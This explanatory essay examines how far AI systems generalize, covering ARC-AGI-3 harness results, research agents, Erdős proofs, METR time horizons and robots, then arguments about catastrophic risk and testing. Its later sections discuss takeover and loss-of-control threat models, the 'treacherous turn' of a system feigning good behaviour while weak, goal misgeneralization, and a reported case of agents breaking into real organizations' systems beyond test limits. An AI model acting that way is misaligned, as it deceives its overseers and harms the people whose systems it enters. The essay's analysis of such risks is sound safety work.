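ARC Prize released an example to show that anyone can score 100 per cent on the public games, which is why it never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. The distinction between general and game-specific systems is less clear in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, which claims a near-perfect score for a general toolkit with a harness based on research into these games. Its agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from custom harnesses to end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

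The rules about harnesses don't cover how a model is prepared in training. ARC Prize counts practice on large numbers of imitation games as overfitting, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Such practice could raise a model's score even on the Standard harness, which is meant to test the model alone.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September, GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort:

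| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the second harness, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference to the score. Even with reasoning switched off, which should leave little private reasoning to retain, the score was 96.7 per cent instead of 35.2. The summaries may therefore matter more than the retained reasoning, but ARC Prize reports results only for the two features together.

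With that harness and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The finding also weakens the complaint about the squared penalty, since squaring does little to lower the score of a system that either plays well or fails.

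Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one, a single line could record the order for lengthening and shortening two coloured parts of a machine. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes this test's result to the model and its tools together.

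The efficiency score doesn't include monetary cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it. Chollet's original definition also excludes monetary cost, but it would matter to a company with unfamiliar work to do.

### A jump in one measure and not the other

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. With both memory settings on, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the harder private ones, in similar but not identical harnesses. The improvement is therefore large whether or not the models could keep their reasoning. Comparing Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent would also credit the new model with the effect of the memory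 settings.

The two models scored similarly on the broad Artificial Analysis index, with Sol at 59 in July and Astra at 57 in October, though on different versions of the index.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 score too close to tell apart on Epoch AI's index, but on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Fable-class models scored about 20 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because ARC Prize did not test the Pro version of GPT-5.5, and the official harness may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. A difference of that size would still be surprising if the index and ARC-AGI-3 measured the same ability.

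This pattern fits the view that breadth and transfer can improve independently. A model that gets better at exploring, or at keeping track of what it has found, may gain little on tests that state the task in full and mostly reward knowledge. However, the same pattern would appear if developers had trained their models on thousands of small grid games. The models would then have gained breadth in a domain that the indices leave out.

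Testing Astra on interactive games with a different format would help separate these explanations, as Witness did for Opus 5. Even if Astra had such practice, the hidden games still provide some evidence of generalization, because their particular rules were new to it. They were less clearly new to OpenAI, which had known the format for months and could prepare for it, so the result is weaker evidence of developer-aware generalization than the same score would have been in March.

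### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

In the spring, Chollet said that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize later described Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization but did not claim that the model was AGI. Unlike much of the real world, the games have a narrow format, rules that always work the same way, and a definite end.

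This is consistent with ARC Prize's description of its human results in April as the "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. Failing a test that ordinary people pass can show that a system lacks general intelligence, even if passing would not show that the system has it. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn, but one studio made all 135 games under one set of design rules. By Baxter's reasoning, success on these games is good evidence that a system will do well on the studio's next game, but much weaker evidence that it could learn to run a warehouse.

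TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth version of the test and planned a fifth. Since Astra, ARC Prize has been looking at how to test whether AI can improve itself and whether it can produce open-ended innovation. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. ARC-AGI-4 will need a different basis for scoring, because nobody can count the actions a person needs to finish a task that has no fixed end.

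## Open-ended work, 2025 and 2026: research, unsolved mathematics and unfamiliar homes

Much of the work that people would like to give to machines has no right answer written down beforehand. Such work can test transfer better than any published benchmark, because developers cannot train a model on an answer that does not exist yet.

Open-ended work is also harder to score, because someone has to judge the result, and judges are expensive and often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer could also submit dozens of machine-written papers and announce only those accepted.

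A system can also find a new answer without working in a new domain. For example, answering an open question about language models may require only methods that appear in thousands of published papers.

### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble its earlier data. The papers' findings were not on the web, so they were new to the agents, but the field was familiar because the web text used to train models includes a great deal of AI research.

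Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for experiments, and access to the web. They did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

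The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on tables gave up six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

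Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers and never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better in that it found a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made no novel contribution.

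Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's organizers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The study also had no human comparison. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and a capable researcher given six days might also have had a paper rejected. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use the resources they had, so more time would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

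Because the field was familiar, the result provides little evidence about how agents would cope with a new domain. It shows that an agent can be good at reading papers, writing code and running experiments without being able to combine those skills into good research. Testing each skill separately would not have revealed this problem. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game and could write notes on what they had learned. Their play had not improved after 30 trials, which is more direct evidence of difficulty in learning something unfamiliar.

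A later study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found similar weaknesses in models doing work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

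### Problems that nobody had solved

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses this to test models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture.

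A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
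| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside larger graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. Astra's score of 3 per cent is a poor guide to its chance on any particular problem, because ten of the fourteen successful attempts were on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time.

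The score also depends on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that Astra disproved problem 1 in the official run too, but at a cost of $405. Astra could spend that much only because Epoch AI had underestimated its prices, so the solution did not count.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 17 solutions cannot be compared with Astra's two, because they didn't come from one system working within a fixed budget.

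In Problem 1, for example, Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* positive whole numbers if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for large enough *n*, the largest number can be less than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, such as 0.01 × 2ⁿ.

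Neither Astra nor its developers could have known this result, so the solution meets the developer-aware standard for a new problem. But the domain was familiar, since mathematicians have written about these subjects for decades and Epoch AI gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change in existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea.

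A solution can still involve transfer between branches of a subject. Quanta Magazine describes a proof that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems.

Problems with shorter solutions are much easier for these systems, even if the solutions are unpublished. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers, which did not have to be in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 in total, and a harness built on it solved nine for $1,888. Astra scored only 3 per cent on the Erdős problems, partly because those required formal proofs. One AI proof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But Bloom had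 also chosen problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so the comparison suggests that difficulty, as well as novelty, limits the models.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a given rate of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, length means how long a human expert would take, not how long the model runs. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

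chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon at 50 per cent success, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the horizon at 80 per cent success is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

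Results from inside AI companies look much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on tasks from the company's own researchers generally rose between January and July 2026. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes from a later update of these data. His figure for Google is about 9 minutes. On METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of 4 hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure.

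The two sets of results differ in almost every respect:

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic | The agents that OpenAI's researchers were using |
| Tasks | Prepared tasks with a clear test of success | Requests from daily work, some of them ambiguous |
| Task length | Estimated time for a human expert | Estimated time for a person |
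| Judge of success | Mostly automatic checks | An AI classifier, leaving out unclear outcomes |
| Human help | None | Allowed |

(The right-hand column follows OpenAI's September account. It revised its method for the update that Naam used, and he adjusted the result for impossible requests and faulty tools.)

The estimates of human time may matter most. Naam reports that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers on whom METR based its task lengths. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gap would shrink from 15-fold to 1.5-fold. Naam puts the gap at 33-fold, but he compares OpenAI's figure with an estimate for newer models extrapolated from other benchmarks.

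Short horizons are also imprecise. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small change in success rates could change a 16-minute horizon substantially. METR's own figures also depend on its choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

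OpenAI's tasks involved private code and goals that the models may not have met before, but the domain was still software and AI research, so the gap between the OpenAI and METR results does not measure failed transfer. Stricter rules about independence probably do not explain the lower success rate on OpenAI's tasks either, because human help should have raised it. The results show that a model with a four-hour horizon on METR's tasks cannot necessarily take over every four-hour job.

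### Robots in homes they had not seen

Household robots also have to handle unfamiliar settings, because every home has its own layout, furniture and clutter. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot had to do familiar jobs, such as putting dishes in a sink, clearing items into a drawer and making a bed, in homes that were absent from its training data. Many of the objects were also new to it.

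The researchers varied the number of places their household training data came from, from 3 to 104. Performance generally rose with the number of places. With 104, the model did about as well as one that had also been trained on data from the test homes. The score was the share of steps completed, so a robot could score well without finishing every job.

A hundred homes is few compared with the thousands of levels that agents needed in CoinRun, but those agents started with no prior knowledge. The robot's model had also learned from web images, other kinds of robot and laboratory tasks. Without this broader training, the model performed much worse, even when it was trained in the test homes themselves. Broad training therefore helped the robot in new homes, as it had helped language models with held-out tasks. But the robot was still doing a familiar kind of task, such as tidying a kitchen,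 in an unfamiliar place.

### Where skills carried over

The systems did best when they could tell whether a step had worked. For example, a program runs or crashes, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a plate is either in the sink or not. The research agents could use such signals to repair their machines, but they had none to show whether an experiment had failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was too weak. Their reviewers said the papers were poor, but the agents still had to decide what to do instead.

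This pattern has two possible explanations, with different implications for transfer. Checking may help a system work out an unfamiliar problem, in which case it should also help in a new domain. Or developers may have trained models more heavily on work that a computer can check, making it more familiar to them. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined.

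A checkable task in a domain missing from the training data would help distinguish between these explanations, but none of the studies includes one. Their successes are evidence of transfer to new problems and surroundings within familiar domains. The rejected papers show that even this transfer can fail when the work depends on deciding which approach to pursue.

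## Which kind of generality arguments about catastrophic risk need, 1965 to 2026

The research agents, mathematics models and household robots of 2025 and 2026 succeeded mostly in familiar domains. That is enough for some dangers, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not it can learn anything else. Other warnings concern a machine that keeps achieving its goals after people have noticed the danger and changed the situation. The best-known arguments about catastrophic risk differ in which kind of generality they require, and some assume more generality than they use.

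### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good made the oldest of these arguments in 1965. In a passage that Yudkowsky and many others quote, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful about this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added that it must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

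Good's definition describes breadth, since it covers everything that people do with their minds, but his argument uses only one of those activities, designing machines. A machine that could not hold a conversation could still start the same process if it designed machines better than any person. It is less clear what would keep the process going, because each generation of machines poses a new design problem. Either skill at designing one generation carries over to the next, which would be a modest form of transfer, or someone has to retrain the designer at each step.

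In a draft for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) relies on transfer and warns against confusing general intelligence with Spearman's *g*. In his comparison, *g* describes differences of a few millimetres within a species of giants, while general intelligence separates that species from lizards. Readers who associate intelligence with IQ will picture a machine that is good at chess and mathematics, and overlook one that is better than people at persuasion or long-term strategy.

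Yudkowsky also points out that humans defeated lions and wolves by inventing weapons, not with better claws or teeth. A breadth score based on how other animals compete would have ranked early humans low. The example has a weakness as a forecast, because lions could not respond with inventions of their own, whereas people facing a dangerous machine could. The premise therefore has to be that the machine adapts to new situations better or faster than its human opponents do.

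A system can have goals without being general. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who adopt Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, give chess programs as an example of narrow software that pursues a goal.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition also requires breadth, but his account of how a machine might gain power depends on fewer abilities. He listed six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine with only the first could use it to gain the other five.

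Breadth over those six areas might be enough for a machine to begin a takeover, but it would probably need transfer to finish one, because people would resist in ways that no training data include. The exception would be a machine whose advantage was so large that resistance made no difference.

### Drexler's many narrow services

Drexler (2019) objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* that definitions like Good's and Bostrom's confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer learns.

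Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each for a limited task such as translation or aircraft design. He argues that AI research is also a collection of tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires universal competence. If AI can eventually speed up any human task, it can speed up every part of AI research that people still do. Good's feedback loop could then run through a whole industry without any single generally intelligent machine.

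However, speeding up most of the work is much less effective than speeding up all of it. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast. The project now takes 10.9 days, because people need 10 days for the rest. That is about nine times as fast, and speeding up the automated part further can never make it more than ten times as fast. In 2019, Drexler expected basic innovations to depend on human insight for some time. So the loop becomes explosive only once AI has breadth over nearly all of AI research.

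Drexler includes transfer in the development of new services, which is itself one of his services. He describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In effect, he adds a development service to the office switchboard. When the manager requests a staff rota, this service collects her requirements, builds a rota program, tests it and adds it to the other five. The switchboard and development service can together provide a program for a new job, although none of the six programs can learn one.

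The arrangement lets people inspect each new ability before anyone uses it, but this safeguard lasts only as long as they have the time and skill to check. Drexler also acknowledges that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and he expects criminal and military misuse to arrive sooner than many thought.

### Ngo and the jobs that nobody can train for

In his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, argues that humans control the world largely because of their intelligence. If they build much more intelligent machines whose goals conflict with their own, he says, humanity could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo distinguishes two approaches to AI to explain how machines might become that capable.

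In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that still requires someone to design each use. In the generalization-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no specific training because it builds on what it learned from other tasks. One of his examples is GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word, and it then did very well on several other language tasks.

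The two approaches correspond roughly to breadth and transfer. Ngo treats them as ends of a spectrum, since people can divide up tasks in different ways. For example, if a program learns a game by playing against itself and then faces humans with other styles of play, that could count as the same task or a new one.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He did not expect it to produce a good chief executive, because choosing a company's direction, hiring people and writing speeches all depend on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors and the government, and on how these will change over decades.

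Developers cannot simulate so much of the world well enough to generate training data. They also cannot collect enough real examples, because reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. If 10,000 chief executives each made 100 major decisions a year, they would take 1,000 years to make a billion decisions. The results of many of those decisions would also be unclear for years.

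Ngo concludes that an AI able to run a company will probably have learned the necessary skills on other tasks, such as following instructions in a simulated world. He argues that people do much the same. Evolution and childhood include almost no practice at running a company, yet some adults learn to do it well with little further training. He accepts that a huge effort might train a system directly for the job, but expects more general systems to be able to do it first.

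The argument matters for risk because the jobs that are hardest to train for are often influential. Ngo says that much the same applies to entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who change their fields. If he is right, a machine that could compete with people for control of society would need to transfer what it had learned to unseen domains, and its developers would have had a strong commercial reason to give it that ability.

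In Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo describes learning from a few examples and acting coherently over weeks or months as two further aspects of generality. He thinks both are connected to handling many environments, because a system that only memorizes rules will struggle with all three. Later results suggest that the connection is loose. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on a broad index but very differently on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

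One reply to the argument about chief executives is that nobody needs to automate the whole job. Separate services could draft speeches, assess applicants and forecast sales, while a person decides on strategy. Drexler thinks competition may force people to hand over decisions that must be made quickly, as in trading or combat. But strategic decisions usually leave time to compare options, so he sees little reason for leaders to give them up.

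Ngo's report mentions this picture and doubts that it will scale as far as Drexler claims. In the interview with Filan, he gives one reason to favour a single system, which is that training adjusts all its parts to work together. Developers could also make many copies of such a system cheaply, but he doesn't think numbers would make it safer, since copies of a misaligned system would be misaligned too. (This is not an answer to Drexler, whose services are different systems with different jobs.)

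A second reply is that foundation models may have more relevant data than Ngo assumed. Their training text includes company histories, biographies and business advice, so counting chief executives understates how much a model can read about the job. Web text also contains many of the tasks that researchers later gave GPT-2, which makes GPT-2 an unclear example of transfer. Still, reading about decisions doesn't give a model the experience of making them and seeing the results. The AI agents whose research papers were rejected in 2026 could do the separate parts of research but not combine them well, which is the kind of difficulty to expect if Ngo's argument is right.

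### Carlsmith and Soares

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires less generality at the start. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Breadth over a few such tasks would satisfy the performance condition.

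Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The last column assesses how far each one depends on transfer:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Does it depend on transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Not necessarily |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
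| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Partly, if good behaviour in training fails elsewhere |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | Partly, for the same reason |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | Probably, since people would resist |
| That loss would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

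Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The fifth premise depends most on transfer. If a lack of transfer reduced its probability from 40 to 10 per cent and left the others unchanged, the product would fall to about 1.3 per cent.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on transfer more directly in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that once an AI's capabilities begin to generalize well, they will generalize further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. He argued that failures, such as a bridge falling down, correct bad engineering in every domain, but no similar feedback corrects a system whose goals differ from what its makers wanted.

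Soares compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced successfully. The skills it produced carried over even to spaceflight, but the aim of reproducing did not, since people use contraception. Breadth over known tasks cannot satisfy Soares's premise, because the premise is about what happens outside the situations in training.

The comparison is only one case, and human developers can look ahead and retrain a system, which evolution could not do. Good behaviour may also generalize along with skill, as FLAN's ability to follow instructions on new tasks suggests. But a system can follow instructions well without sharing the purpose behind them.

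### One domain, a few domains or unforeseen ones

In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the goal, the plan and much of the adaptability. Someone who wants to spread a disease may lack only the technical knowledge, so a model that provides it can be dangerous even if it is skilled in just one domain. The same is true of a model that finds weaknesses in software for a criminal. Defenders will repair some of those weaknesses, but finding new ones is still a familiar kind of task.

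Loss of control through automated AI research may require AI to be competent in only a few domains, such as programming, mathematics and experimental design. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) discusses a safety plan that rests on the same premise. Developers would first build an AI that is expert in AI research, then have it solve the alignment problem, and only then deploy general AI. The essay explains that the plan is attractive because AI research is a narrower task than general intelligence, but it rejects the plan.

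If the premise is true, it also makes the danger more plausible, because rapid automated progress could begin before anyone has built a general system. The first systems in that process might have only breadth, but they could design successors that also have transfer. People would then face a machine that can adapt to their countermeasures.

A system that outmanoeuvres people in situations nobody foresaw needs transfer from the outset. People who notice a hostile system might disconnect machines, move work onto paper or feed it false information, and each response makes the system's situation less familiar. Opponents would try to make as many of its tasks as possible come from unseen domains, so a system with strong transfer could be more dangerous than one with more breadth.

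Speed can partly make up for a lack of transfer. A system that does its damage within an hour may never face an organized response.

### When skill carries over but the goal does not

A system that loses its skill in a new setting is unlikely to outwit anyone there. A more worrying failure is goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

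*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

The researchers then tested the trained agent on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skill at moving through levels had carried over without the intended goal of getting the coin. The failure became less common when the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

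More training on the same kind of levels would not have solved the problem. Extra levels can improve an agent's skill, but if the coin is at the end of every level, even a million levels contain no information about whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the end.

The experiment shows that skill and goal can generalize differently, which Soares's argument requires. It does not show that a large model would develop a dangerous goal, because the agent was small and the new levels belonged to a familiar domain. Developers could fix CoinRun by moving the coin because they knew which two goals to tell apart. For a system that enters unforeseen domains, nobody knows in advance which goals coincided in training.

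### What a list of dangerous domains can certify

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangers and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year also includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure it, which is sensible for a test but excludes dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

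Testing a model against a list of known dangers works well for detecting those dangers. If a model gives a novice serious help with a known weapon in a realistic test, it is dangerous whatever its other abilities. Testers do not need to establish whether the model remembered the method or worked it out.

A result below the threshold is harder to interpret. Five tests could certify the office switchboard because they cover everything it can do. But the newcomer that learned to write rotas would have failed a test of rota writing on Monday and passed it by Friday, though its makers changed nothing. Tests of its current skills therefore cannot certify what it will be able to do after a week in a new domain.

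A random sample of domains would not solve this either. If 60 domains picked at random were all safe, a tester could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all domains were dangerous. With 10,000 domains, nearly 500 could still be dangerous, and a single one might be enough for a catastrophe. Real lists contain dangers people have already thought of, so they are not random samples.

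GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the harness matters too. Someone who gives a model better memory or tools after a safety test may therefore create a system the test did not measure.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) compares designing a safe AI system with designing a nuclear reactor. Engineers can foresee that a reactor's valves or computers will fail, and design it so that these failures do not cause a disaster. They have no comparable list of likely failures for a system that acts in contexts that neither its designers nor its users foresaw. Even Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, only that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

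Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that developers of a general system would have to verify what it is trying to do, because they could not check that it behaves safely in every context. They admit that this would sound odd, like an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but insists that the design is safe. A system's goal is also difficult to verify by observing its behaviour. In a video game with a coin at the end of every level, an agent whose goal was to get the coin would behave like one whose goal was to reach the end.

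In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of tests and broken into real organizations' systems, so even a skill on the list can appear in a setting the testers did not plan for.

### The case for concentrating on known domains

Known domains may nevertheless cover most of the plausible harm. There are a limited number of ways to kill millions of people or disable a country, and the obvious ones involve disease, advanced weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Even an original plan would probably need some familiar steps, such as breaking into computers, obtaining money or persuading people to help. Tests of those skills could reveal the danger even if nobody had foreseen the whole plan.

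Misuse also doesn't require models to get better at transfer, and some people already want to cause harm. A developer with limited time may therefore prevent more harm by testing whether a model can help with known weapons than by trying to imagine unknown ones.

Developers can also extend the list as they learn. Drexler expects AI abilities to arrive gradually, so people will have experience with behaviour that causes problems but not catastrophes. On that view, most unforeseen dangers would appear first on a small scale, and developers could add tests for them before they became severe.

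These are good reasons to test the known domains first, but they do not make a list complete. A dangerous plan can consist of steps that look harmless individually, such as renting computers, hiring contractors and moving money. Small warnings may also fail to appear if a system understands its situation. In what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", a system with a harmful goal behaves well while it is weak because people would otherwise stop it.

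How often developers need to repeat the tests depends on how the system changes. If its abilities change only when it gets a new version or new tools, developers can test it then. A system that learns during use needs tests while it is working, and limits on what it can do between tests. A monthly test could have missed the week in which the office newcomer learned to write a rota.
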